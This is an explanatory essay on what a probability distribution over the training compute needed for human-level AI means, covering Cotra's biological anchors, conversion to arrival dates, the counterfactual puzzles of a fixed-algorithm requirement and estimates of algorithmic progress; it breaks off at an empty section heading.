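# What a probability distribution over the compute needed for human-level AI means

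## What is a compute-requirement distribution, and how is it used?

A compute-requirement distribution is a probability distribution over the amount of computation needed to train an AI system of some stated ability, usually at or near human level. Forecasters use it to estimate when such a system might arrive. As computing power gets cheaper and companies spend more on it, the largest training run that anyone can afford grows from year to year, and at some point it may be large enough to produce the system. Nobody knows how much computation that would take, so the distribution represents how likely a forecaster thinks the different possible amounts are.

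Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described an earlier, cruder version of this method in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. She recalled that in the 1990s Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others estimated the computing power of the human brain, followed the falling price of hardware, and expected general AI once that much computing power cost something like $1,000 or $10,000. In her view, they had left out the computation needed to find the right program, which even a computer powerful enough to run a mind would still need.

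In current AI, that search is training. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay account of Cotra's work, describes training as trial and error on a massive scale. A neural network starts in a random state. Each example, such as a photograph labeled "dog" or "cat", shifts the network's internal connections a little so that the right answer becomes more likely on similar photographs. After enough examples, the network can tell dogs from cats. Each trial takes more compute if the network is bigger or the task takes longer to attempt.

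### FLOP and powers of ten

Compute is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. It excludes inference compute, which is the compute used to run the finished model. The speed of a chip (or, by analogy, of a brain) is a rate, measured in FLOP per second.

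AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) to train. PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, took about 2.5e24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. PaLM's training run was therefore somewhat more than one order of magnitude (OOM), or factor of ten, larger than AlphaStar's.

Charts of compute requirements nearly always have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which every factor of ten takes up the same width. This keeps the smaller values legible. On an ordinary axis one metre long with 1e41 at its right-hand end, 1e38 would be a millimetre from the left end and 1e31 about the width of an atom from it. A better reason for the logarithmic axis is that an estimate of the requirement is a product of several uncertain quantities, and when quantities multiply, their logarithms add. If a forecaster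 might be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the axis shows the error symmetrically, as two OOM each way.

### Cotra's distribution

The main historical example is Cotra's long draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which forecasts transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Her test for this was economic growth ten times as fast as today's, so that the world economy would double in about two and a half years instead of 25. To get a question she could put numbers on, she asked how much computation it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train a single model that would have this effect once many copies of it were at work. She told Filan that a "virtual human", able to do remote work about as well and as cheaply as a person, would be enough, though perhaps a little more than necessary.

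For most of her estimates she used one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time in which it handles as much material as a person handles in one second. For a language model, Epoch AI explains, that amount is three or four words of text. H is the length of the effective horizon in subjective seconds. The horizon is how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well, and each horizon counts as one data point. It may be a single word, if the task is to predict the next word, or a ten-minute game of StarCraft that ends in a win or a loss. For evolution, it is an animal's life up to the point where it has reproduced or failed to. The bracket gives the number of horizons the model needs, which grows with P, the number of adjustable parameters in the network. Cotra based K and α on earlier training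 runs, with a central value of 0.8 for α.

One of Cotra's side calculations applies the formula to a specific case. Suppose someone wants a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does, and that a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size would be big enough, with 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters. Learning a game takes about an hour, so H is 3,600. With K at 1,700, the bracket comes to about 6.5e10 horizons, and the total to about 2e25 FLOP. (Her written calculation has 1e11 where the parameter count belongs, but her answer of 2e25 fits 3e9.) At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, which she considered optimistic for 2020, the run would have cost $200 million.

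The inputs are much less certain for a transformative model, so Cotra based her estimates on anchors, which are biological quantities used as starting points. She put the human brain at about 1e15 FLOP per second, relying on a study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. She guessed that a transformative model would run on ten times as much, because engineered things tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. If it resembled the networks of 2020, such a model would have around 3e14 parameters. Three of her six anchors start from this brain-sized network and differ only in the horizon.

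The other three anchors are based on a human lifetime, evolution and the genome. The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain does from birth to age 32. At 1e15 FLOP per second for 1e9 seconds, that is 1e24 FLOP. Cotra raised this by about three OOM, partly because existing models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, roughly 1e25 FLOP per second over 1e16 seconds. The genome anchor assumes a model that does as much computation per second as the brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5e8, with horizons of a year or more.

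| Anchor | Starting point | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation up to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon around 32 seconds | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, genome's parameter count | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon around 9 hours | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon around a year | 1e38 | 15% |
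| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | no estimate | 10% |

These figures come from Cotra's report. Some summaries give different figures. For example, Epoch AI's summary gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and the long horizon 20%, the reverse of Cotra's weights.

Each anchor has its own bell-like curve around its median, and the final distribution is the weighted sum of these curves. The weights are Cotra's judgement of how likely each anchor is to describe the true minimum. She treated the long-horizon network as a cautious default and gave 80% to the claim that it, or something needing less compute, would work. Most of that 80% went to the less demanding anchors, since researchers might find ways to give a model useful feedback long before a year is up. Most of the criticism was about the weights. Cotra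 told Filan that assigning them was the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise", and that she had tried weighting every anchor equally as a check. The median hardly moved. But the chances of arrival within five or ten years, which Open Philanthropy cared about most, changed a good deal, because equal weights roughly triple the share of the lifetime anchor, which holds most of the probability at the low-compute end.

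Cotra also reduced the probability at the low end of the distribution. She argued that if a training run of AlphaStar's size, which cost about $1 million, were enough to produce a transformative model, some company would have trained one already. She therefore set the probability of anything below 1e23 FLOP to roughly zero, applied a penalty that gradually weakened between 1e23 and 1e27, and made no adjustment above that. The correction removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 1e27 to the 1e28 in the table. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the rest lost very little.

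The last row of the table covers the chance that even the compute needed to rerun evolution would not be enough. Cotra thought 10% was about right and 25% was defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. Her main reason was that AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar is plainly more capable than the jellyfish-like creatures that had the first nervous systems. Her method gives no way to estimate how much more compute would be needed in this case, so she did not assign the 10% to any particular amount. In her date forecast, she assumed it meant no transformative AI this century.

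Cotra told Filan that the resulting distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude (OOM). The medians in the table cover only 13 of them, from 1e28 to 1e41. The rest comes from the spread of the individual curves, some of which are very broad. For the lifetime anchor, for example, she used a standard deviation of about five OOM.

### From a requirement to a date

A distribution over FLOP says nothing about years until someone adds a forecast of how much compute a project will be able to buy. Write R for the requirement and C(Y) for the largest training run that anyone can afford by year Y. Then

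P(arrival by year Y) = P(R ≤ C(Y)).

On the chart, this is the area under the curve to the left of C(Y). As the years pass, C(Y) moves to the right and the area grows.

The comparison in Cotra's model depends on three trends, as Epoch AI describes them. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, also up to a limit. Combining these trends with the distribution gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

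The equation assumes that human-level AI is built as soon as the computation is affordable, which Cotra acknowledged is a proxy. Human-level AI could arrive later if there is money for the computation but no suitable data or training environments. It could also arrive sooner, in effect, if several specialised systems together had the same impact before any single model could.

Her distribution is a mixture of seven pieces and is awkward to work with by hand, so here is a simpler one, invented for illustration. The base-10 logarithm of the requirement follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 32 and standard deviation 3. The median is therefore 1e32 FLOP, and each standard deviation is a factor of a thousand.

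A table of the normal curve gives the probabilities. A run of 1e29 FLOP is one standard deviation below the median on the log scale, so the chance that it suffices is 16%. A run of 1e26 FLOP is two below, and the chance is 2.3%. The middle 80% of the distribution extends 1.28 standard deviations, or 3.8 OOM, to either side of the median, from roughly 1e28 to 1e36 FLOP. The mean compute requirement is not a useful summary because rare, very large values dominate it. It is about 2e42 FLOP, ten OOM above the median.

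Combining the distribution with a forecast of compute growth gives dates. Suppose that the largest affordable run in some starting year is 1e26 FLOP, and that Cotra's three trends continue at their initial rates, with algorithmic progress at the middle of its range and no ceilings. If halving the requirement counts the same as doubling the compute, the three trends together multiply effective compute by ten about every 2.6 years. The probability of arrival starts at 2.3%, reaches 16% after roughly eight years and 50% after fifteen. The step from 1e26 to 1e27 adds only 2.5 percentage points, whereas the step from 1e31 to 1e32 adds 13, though both take the same time. If the median is wrong by one order of magnitude, the date when the probability reaches 50% moves by just 2.6 years, so a forecaster can be very uncertain about the requirement and still estimate which decades are likely.

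This arithmetic assumes that R is a definite quantity, about which a forecaster can be right or wrong. But how much compute a system needs depends on its algorithms, and researchers keep finding better ones. "Human-level" is also imprecise, so two people could look at the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies. And the forecast resolves at most once, so there is no series of similar cases against which to check a figure like 16%.

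## Which requirement is meant, and is there a fact about it?

"The compute needed for human-level AI" has no value until someone states the conditions. Written as a function, the requirement is

Let R(A, T, D, E) be the least training compute, in FLOP, with which methods A, data D and engineering effort E produce a system that reaches threshold T.

A is the set of algorithms developers may use, for example everything known in 2020. T is the capability the system must have. D is everything the system learns from, including text, images and simulated environments. E is the work and time people put into tuning the training run.

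The choice of threshold alone can change the estimate by several orders of magnitude. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended Cotra's model to estimate how quickly AI would go from doing some of the world's cognitive work to doing all of it. His best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, AI that can perform all cognitive tasks would require 1e36 FLOP, and AI that can perform 20% of them, weighted by economic value, would require 1e32 FLOP. He thought this gap of four orders of magnitude could be as small as one or as large as eight.

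The time a training run takes is easier to overlook. In his interview with Cotra, Filan pointed out that a run of 1e30 FLOP would take roughly three centuries on a computer that does 1e20 FLOP per second. Cotra replied that much of the work can happen in parallel. A model that must train on 100 million examples can often process them 100,000 at a time and finish in 1,000 steps. She thought this was reasonably likely to work for the anchors with low and middle compute requirements, and was unsure about the evolution anchor and the longest horizons. If parallel training doesn't work for those, a company could afford the computation and still wait decades for the result.

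Giving developers more algorithms, data or effort can never raise R, because they can ignore what they don't need. Setting a higher threshold can never lower it. So a forecaster who allows a few more years of tuning without saying so will get a lower number, and two forecasters can disagree about "the" requirement even if they agree on all the facts.

### Three quantities under one name

The phrase can mean the minimum compute over all possible algorithms, including undiscovered ones. For a precise threshold this minimum is a definite number, but it isn't useful, because one possible program already contains the finished model and just copies it out. Cotra's brain-sized network has around 3e14 parameters, so this program would "train" it in roughly that many steps. A useful minimum has to exclude programs that contain too much of the answer, and there is no obvious way to decide how much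 is too much. For example, Cotra mentions that researchers might build an infant's intuitive grasp of physics and psychology into a model by hand.

Nobody could observe this minimum either, because no experiment can show that nothing would work with less compute. Any success would only set an upper bound, and the human brain may already have set one. If a newborn's way of learning counts as an algorithm, the minimum is at most the 1e24 FLOP on which the lifetime anchor is based.

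The fixed-algorithm requirement is the compute needed for human-level AI using only the methods of a named year. Cotra's distribution describes this requirement for 2020. Nobody is likely to observe the number directly, because by the time anyone can afford 1e34 FLOP, researchers will have better algorithms and no reason to spend the money on old ones. A failed run with the old methods would at least show that the requirement is higher than the compute used in that run, provided the team had the data and had tuned the run well. It is less clear whether the fixed-algorithm requirement is a definite number, and most of this section is about that question.

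The compute of the first success is the amount that the first system to cross the threshold uses. It will be a definite number once that has happened, and the developer could read it from its own records after settling what to count, such as whether to include failed runs, pilot experiments and the compute used to generate training data. The total may be well above what was necessary, because a developer that doesn't know the requirement wouldn't know when to stop.

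An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the last two can be. Suppose the fixed-algorithm requirement for 2020 is 1e32 FLOP, and better algorithms halve the compute needed every two and a half years. After six halvings, the requirement with 2035 methods is 1.6e30 FLOP. A company then trains a system that crosses the threshold with 5e30 FLOP, a twentieth of the 2020 requirement. To work out the 2020 requirement from that run, an analyst would have to know that the company overshot by a factor of about three and that algorithms had improved by a factor of 64. The training records contain neither number. An analyst who had the overshoot right but put the improvement at a factor of 1,000 would conclude that the 2020 requirement had been 1.6e33 FLOP, which is sixteen times too high.

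This may be why forecasting tournaments keep to quantities that people can look up. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into Cotra's model where they match one of her inputs. For example, participants forecast how much more efficiently developers would be able to train image classifiers by 2024 and 2030. They did not forecast the 2020 compute requirement, and according to the write-up, they would probably not have accepted all of Cotra's figures.

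### What counts as an algorithm of 2020

Hardly anyone uses "2020 algorithms" literally, to mean the code of 2020 with only the scale setting increased, because a program that runs well on a thousand chips needs a lot of rework before it runs on a million.

Cotra allows researchers a few years of work. When she considers whether a search could find a transformative model, she includes optimisation methods "researchers could design in a few years of effort". For the lifetime anchor, she asks whether two to five years would be enough to make models learn far more from each example than they do now. She also assumes that the data and environments are available. She counts an anchor as right if researchers come up with any training run of about the size it predicts, whether or not it looks like the one she sketched.

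Davidson imagines that experts in 2020 receive the new quantity of compute, and he explicitly allows them about two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. In his framework, he assumes that some amount of compute would be enough for them to succeed. He treats later progress in algorithms as reducing that amount, and leaves out data and environments.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, limits which new ideas are allowed by their size rather than their date. He allows engineering such as tuning a model's settings, but not inventions on the scale of the Transformer, the 2017 network design that modern language models are built on. He too assumes that developers can get the data they need, without claiming to know what data that would be.

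These definitions agree on most cases but not all. In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on about 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had used about the same compute. Whether the new scaling rule counts as an algorithm of 2020 depends on the definition. Shah could call it tuning because it needed no new architecture, and Davidson's experts would probably have found it, since the actual discovery took two years, but on the literal reading it came too late.

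If ordinary research halves the requirement every two to three years, then the allowance for two to five years of it lowers the requirement by a factor of 1.6 to 5.7, which is less than one OOM in a distribution that spans 22.

But research with an enormous budget might not be ordinary. A team with 1e35 FLOP could use 1% of it to run ten billion experiments, each as large as AlphaStar's whole training run. These might well uncover a method that makes most of the remaining 99% unnecessary. The team would have started with the algorithms of 2020 but replaced them along the way, so it isn't clear whether the fixed-algorithm requirement should be the full 1e35 FLOP or the smaller amount the team would end up using.

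### Is re-running evolution a way of scaling up?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster with shorter timelines than Cotra's, raised a version of this problem with Shah. Shah had said he was fairly willing to believe that 2020 algorithms would produce transformative AI if scaled far enough. Kokotajlo took this to refer only to the lower-compute anchors. He suggested that the genome and medium-horizon anchors, and everything above them, arguably describe a search for new algorithms, and that this is most true of the evolution anchor. He also found it odd to say that anyone "could" scale up that far, because these anchors require so much compute.

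Shah counted all three brain-sized networks as scaling up 2020 algorithms, whatever their horizon. He said evolution would also count if someone simulated a world of agents, each controlled by a neural network, and improved the networks by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting the connections to get better results. It would not count if someone wrote a long string of parameters that, like DNA, specifies how to build an agent's brain, then changed the string at random and kept the changes that helped.

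Kokotajlo then asked whether evolution had already provided a figure for how much compute would be enough, even before Cotra's report. Shah thought this depended on what repeating evolution meant. Simulating physics at the scale of the real world, starting from bacteria, would be enough, but it would take far more compute than the evolution anchor and require knowing starting conditions that nobody knows. Simulating animals in a world roughly like the ancestral one might fit within the anchor's 1e41 FLOP, but he saw no clear reason to expect that to succeed.

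How much of Cotra's probability counts as scaling depends heavily on the classification. The lifetime and short-horizon anchors hold 25% of it, while the three brain-sized networks, which Shah accepts as scaling, hold 65%. Kokotajlo was asking what Shah meant and did not propose redrawing the curve. But if someone moved every anchor that involves a search for algorithms into the "none of these" row, that row would grow from 10% to 75%, and the fixed-algorithm requirement would no longer have a finite median.

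Even the lifetime anchor is hard to classify. It requires the least compute of the anchors, but Cotra told Filan that it describes what would happen if people could write down the baby's development algorithm, which sounds more like an invention than like scaling.

Cotra's broad rule is better for forecasting dates, because a company with enough compute to repeat evolution's search can get its result, whatever the method is called. A strict rule would give the phrase "2020 algorithms" a clearer meaning, but the distribution would then leave out some of the ways the system might be produced.

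### What could a 60% chance of "having the algorithms" mean?

A different difficulty arises when a forecaster treats algorithms as something one either has or lacks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They listed ten things that must all go right before AI can do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour, estimated the chance of each given the ones before it, and multiplied these chances to get 0.4%. The first item is that "we invent algorithms for transformative AGI", to which they gave 60%.

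Critics asked what it meant to give a 60% chance of having the algorithms by 2043. One argued that the machine learning of 2013 could have done almost anything current machine learning can do, given far more compute and enough fiddling. If so, algorithms differ in how much compute they need, and there is no moment at which the required ones come into existence. A 40% chance of not having them by 2043 could mean a 40% chance that no amount of compute would be enough, or a 40% chance that the job would take much more compute than a brain uses. These are very different claims. The same critic objected to drawing conclusions from AI's slow progress, because people had seen only what the algorithms did with small amounts of compute, which is weak evidence of how hard the problems are when compute is plentiful.

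The two answered that they meant algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and compute. This gives the 60% a meaning only once someone specifies how much time and compute is realistic, and it brings compute back into an item that was supposed to be about algorithms. They gave 16% to their third item, that the cost of running the system falls below $25 an hour. That estimate already includes a spread of four orders of magnitude either way in how much computation the system might need. An inefficient algorithm could therefore count against the forecast twice, unless the 16% is conditional on the first item being met.

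This hardly changes the headline figure. Replacing 60% with 100%, and changing nothing else, raises the product from 0.4% to 0.67%. But the critics' point applies to any forecast of whether the algorithms exist. A compute-requirement distribution avoids it by describing how much compute each set of algorithms needs, though it must still include some probability that some sets can't produce human-level AI with any amount of compute.

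### Would it have been enough?

Nobody in 2020 had 1e34 FLOP, and Cotra's distribution concerns what would have followed if somebody had. Philosophers call a statement of this kind a counterfactual. The standard theories of counterfactuals come from Robert Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968) and David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973). On both theories, roughly, "if I had dropped this cup, it would have broken" is true when the cup breaks in the possible worlds most like ours except that I drop it.

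This works less well when the "if" part could come true in several ways that require equally small changes. W. V. Quine's example is the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, Bizet might have been Italian or Verdi might have been French, and nothing favours one over the other. For Lewis, "Bizet would have been Italian" is false because he is French in some of the nearest worlds, and "Bizet would not have been Italian" is false because he is Italian in others. Stalnaker held that any way of choosing a single nearest world makes one of the two statements true. Since nothing determines which world is nearest, he treated each statement as neither true nor false.

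The "if" part of the compute question has the same problem. At Cotra's price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, 1e34 FLOP would cost $1e17, about a thousand times the yearly output of the world economy, so we have to imagine some way for the experts to have obtained it. If chips had been getting cheaper much faster for decades, researchers would have worked with far bigger models during that time, and the algorithms of 2020 would have been different. To keep the algorithms fixed, the compute has to appear suddenly. Lewis's theory can accommodate that, since it allows a small miracle at the point where the imagined history departs from the real one, although this miracle is arguably too large to count as small. Even then, the scenario has many versions. The compute might go to one laboratory or to the whole field, for two years or for five, with or without anyone who knows how to program such a machine.

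The choice between the two theories affects whether there can be a distribution. In a probability distribution, the chance that 1e34 FLOP would have been enough and the chance that it would not have been enough must add up to one. On Lewis's theory both statements can be false, so the two chances can add up to less than one. Stalnaker's theory suits forecasters better. Under his theory, each fully specified version of the story has its own requirement. An amount of compute would have been enough if it exceeds the requirement in every version, and would not have been enough if it falls short in every version. If it exceeds the requirement in some versions and falls short in others, the question of whether it would have been enough has no answer.

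The illustrative curve from earlier has a median of 1e32 FLOP and a standard deviation of three OOM, which gives a 16% chance that 1e29 FLOP is enough. If different versions of the story move the requirement by up to one OOM in either direction, that chance lies anywhere between 9% and 25%, depending on the version. A forecaster who quotes "16%" is therefore too precise, but the curve still separates amounts that are very probably too small from amounts that are very probably enough.

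Alan Hájek, a philosopher at the Australian National University, has a more radical objection. In *Most Counterfactuals Are False*, a manuscript that has circulated for years, he argues that chance alone makes nearly all counterfactuals false. If I had dropped the cup, it would almost certainly have fallen, but physics leaves a tiny chance that it would have done something else. So it might not have fallen, and therefore it is false that it would have fallen.

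Training a network involves much more chance than dropping a cup. The network starts in a random state and sees its examples in a random order, and large runs sometimes go wrong for reasons nobody can work out. By Hájek's standard, "1e34 FLOP would have been enough" is false even if a run of that size would have succeeded 999 times in a thousand.

The sensible response is to define the requirement as the least compute at which a run would have had, say, an even chance of success. A run that would have succeeded 999 times in a thousand then easily meets the threshold. The choice of an even chance is arbitrary but makes little difference. If the success rate climbs from 10% to 90% within one OOM, changing the threshold within that range moves the requirement by at most one OOM. Hájek also objects to counterfactuals whose "if" part is too unspecific, and the new definition doesn't address that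 objection. A chance of success is defined only for particular experts with a particular plan, not for "experts with more compute" in general.

### The case for a fact

Someone who thinks the fixed-algorithm requirement is real can point out that scientists often make claims about experiments nobody has run. An engineer can say at what load a bridge would collapse without loading it, because steel behaves according to regular laws. Neural networks have regularities too. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. If the curve follows a law, there is a fact about what the error would have been at larger scales.

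People can also run small versions of the experiment. A laboratory today could train a model with 2020 methods and ten or a hundred times the compute that anyone had then. Researchers who measure algorithmic progress do something similar when they compare old and new methods on the same task. At these scales, the question of what 2020 algorithms would have done has an answer that anyone with the budget can check, although people may disagree about what counts as tuning.

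This reply is convincing near the data but much weaker further out. Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor is ten orders of magnitude more compute than PaLM's training run used, and that gap is wider than the whole range over which Kaplan and colleagues fitted their trends. They noticed that two of those trends contradict each other at around 1e24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one must stop holding. The trends also predict only a model's error in predicting the next word, and we can't work out from any scaling law how low that error must be before a model transforms the economy.

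### A comparison with climate sensitivity

For decades, climate scientists have used equilibrium climate sensitivity, a quantity defined only by an idealised experiment. It is how much the Earth's surface would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and then stayed constant until the climate settled. Nobody will ever run this experiment, which would take many centuries. By convention it also holds the great ice sheets fixed, although in reality they would melt over that time, much as Cotra holds algorithms fixed although researchers will improve them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change still gave a best estimate of 3 °C in its Sixth Assessment Report (2021), with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, and few people doubt that these figures describe something.

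So a distribution can make sense even if nobody will observe the quantity and its definition contains some artificial conventions. But climate scientists are much better placed to estimate their quantity than AI forecasters are. Carbon dioxide is already about 50% above its preindustrial level, so the world has gone a good part of the way to a doubling. Past ice ages and warm periods also serve as natural experiments on the planet itself. The nearest thing to a natural experiment for AI is evolution, which produced human intelligence through a different process from AI development.

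The larger difference is that the fixed-algorithm requirement depends on what people would have thought of. The climate follows the same physics whatever anyone discovers, but the compute requirement could change if Davidson's experts had a good idea in their third year. The definition could leave out the experts and instead specify a published training recipe and a mechanical rule for tuning it. The requirement would then be about as well defined as climate sensitivity, at least for a precise threshold, but less useful for predicting dates, since no real company would stick to the recipe.

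### If no amount is enough

R is the smallest amount of compute that works, and there may be no such amount. Cotra suggests that the space of possible networks might contain a transformative model, but every search method researchers could devise in a few years might get stuck at one of an astronomical number of poor solutions. More compute would then only allow more runs that get stuck. The 10% in her "none of these" row covers both this case and a milder one, in which some amount works but is larger than the anchors imply, perhaps because the model has to be many orders of magnitude larger than a brain.

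The requirement is unlikely to be strictly infinite, because trying networks at random was also a known method in 2020. If some network of the right size would do, and a test could recognise it, then trying all of them would succeed. But with 3e14 parameters, and only one bit for each, the number of possible networks has about 90 trillion digits, so a forecaster can safely treat the compute needed to try them all as infinite.

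If q is the chance that no amount works, the probability of having enough compute levels off at 1 − q as compute increases, so it never reaches one.

On the illustrative curve, setting q to 10% and shrinking the rest of the probability in proportion moves the median from 1e32 to about 2.6e32 FLOP, which delays the date by roughly a year. At 25%, the median is about 2e33 FLOP and the delay is more than three years. Above 50%, there is no median, and the forecast becomes "probably never, with these algorithms". Davidson in effect sets q to zero, since he assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough.

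Even if no finite amount of compute would be enough with 2020 algorithms, somebody might invent a better method in 2030, and the first success could then use quite modest compute. Repeatedly halving the 2020 requirement can't represent such an invention, because half of infinity is still infinity. Cotra's date forecast avoids this problem by ruling out arrival this century in such cases, an assumption she called somewhat conservative.

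## Can different algorithms and kinds of compute be put on one scale?

To compare a 2030 training run with a requirement stated for 2020 algorithms, forecasters have to adjust for the improvement in algorithms. They usually do this with effective compute, which Davidson defines as physical compute multiplied by a software factor that equals 1 for the algorithms of the base year. If a better algorithm gets the same result with half the FLOP, the factor doubles, which raises effective compute as much as doubling the number of chips would. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software.

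Effective compute combines hardware, spending and algorithms into a single number, which a forecaster can compare with a compute-requirement distribution. But a single software factor is enough only if better algorithms help equally at every scale and on every task. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, describe the gain from a new algorithm as a function f. If the old algorithm needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C). Effective compute treats f as a constant. If f(C) were 10 at 1e20 FLOP and 1,000 at 1e30, the number of FLOP under the old algorithm that one FLOP under the new algorithm replaces would depend on the size of the run.

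### One training run, three values

Suppose a developer trains a human-level system in 2030 with 1e29 physical FLOP. To place this result on a distribution for 2020 algorithms, an analyst has to know how much algorithms improved between 2020 and 2030. The table restates the run's size in 2020-algorithm FLOP for three annual rates of improvement. Cotra assumed a rate close to 1.3-fold a year, and the two higher rates come from later studies. The last column shows the chance that a run of the restated size is enough, based on the illustrative curve with a median of 1e32 FLOP and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

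| Improvement per year | Over ten years | The run in 2020 FLOP | Cotra's nearest anchor | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 14 | 1.4e30 | Short horizon | 27% |
| 3-fold | 59,000 | 5.9e33 | Genome | 72% |
| 6-fold | 60 million | 6e36 | Long horizon | 94% |

The developer's records would contain only the 1e29 figure. The restated values differ by a factor of more than four million, and each corresponds to a different anchor. Even a forecaster with exactly the right curve could have put the chance of success anywhere between 27% and 94%, depending on the rate used.

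### How fast have algorithms improved?

The rate of 3-fold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Anson Ho and others fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found an improvement of about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

Ho returned to the question in 2025 with Denain and other colleagues. Measuring progress over many years is hard partly because new models soon get nearly full marks on old benchmarks (the standard tests of AI models), while old models score close to zero on new ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho's team combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimated both from the scores.

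They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year's rise in b through compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its FLOP by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold a year.

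The estimate is very sensitive to k. With the value from Llama 2, the compute fell about 4-fold a year, and with the value from Llama 3.1 it fell about 20-fold. The full range is from 1-fold, which means no progress, to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different, but kept it because they had no strong reason to leave it out. They also didn't have enough data to test whether k changes as algorithms improve, so they assumed it stays the same, which amounts to assuming a constant multiplier.

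*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a more direct method. For each level of capability, it tracks the least training compute anyone had used to reach that level, and measures how fast that amount fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The overall forecast for the following year was a 20-fold decline, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

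The results for single levels vary widely. The compute fell 30,000-fold a year at one level and 2-fold a year at another, where the estimate is based on two models that came out five weeks apart. A commenter on the *Catch-Up* post objected that some of the trends start from models such as xAI's Grok 3, whose developer is widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so any later model would look efficient by comparison. But dropping Grok 3 and a similar model only lowers the weighted average to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold. The commenter accepted this but still thought the estimates were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

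A larger problem with using this rate to forecast human-level AI is that MIRI measured catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first demonstrates it. Catching up is easier than getting there first because a developer knows the goal is possible and can train a small model on a larger one's output (distillation). To restate the first human-level system in 2020 FLOP, an analyst needs to know how far the old methods would have got with more compute, the same counterfactual that makes the fixed-algorithm requirement hard to determine.

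Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects these and other estimates and gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. If such rates lasted ten years, the 1e29 FLOP in the example could be from 1e32 to 1e46 in 2020 units. On a log scale, this uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 5.5 OOM, compared with 3 OOM for the requirement itself on the illustrative curve. The 5.5 figure is too high, because a rate at either extreme is unlikely to last a decade, but the conversion could still easily contribute more uncertainty than the requirement does.

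Similar estimates of algorithmic progress can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, discusses three well-known estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and about 7.5 months. The 8-month estimate is for the compute needed to train a model to a given level. The 7.5-month estimate comes from falling prices for using models, after correcting for cheaper hardware. Training and running a model can become more efficient for quite different reasons, so these two estimates don't confirm each other.

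### Do the gains depend on scale?

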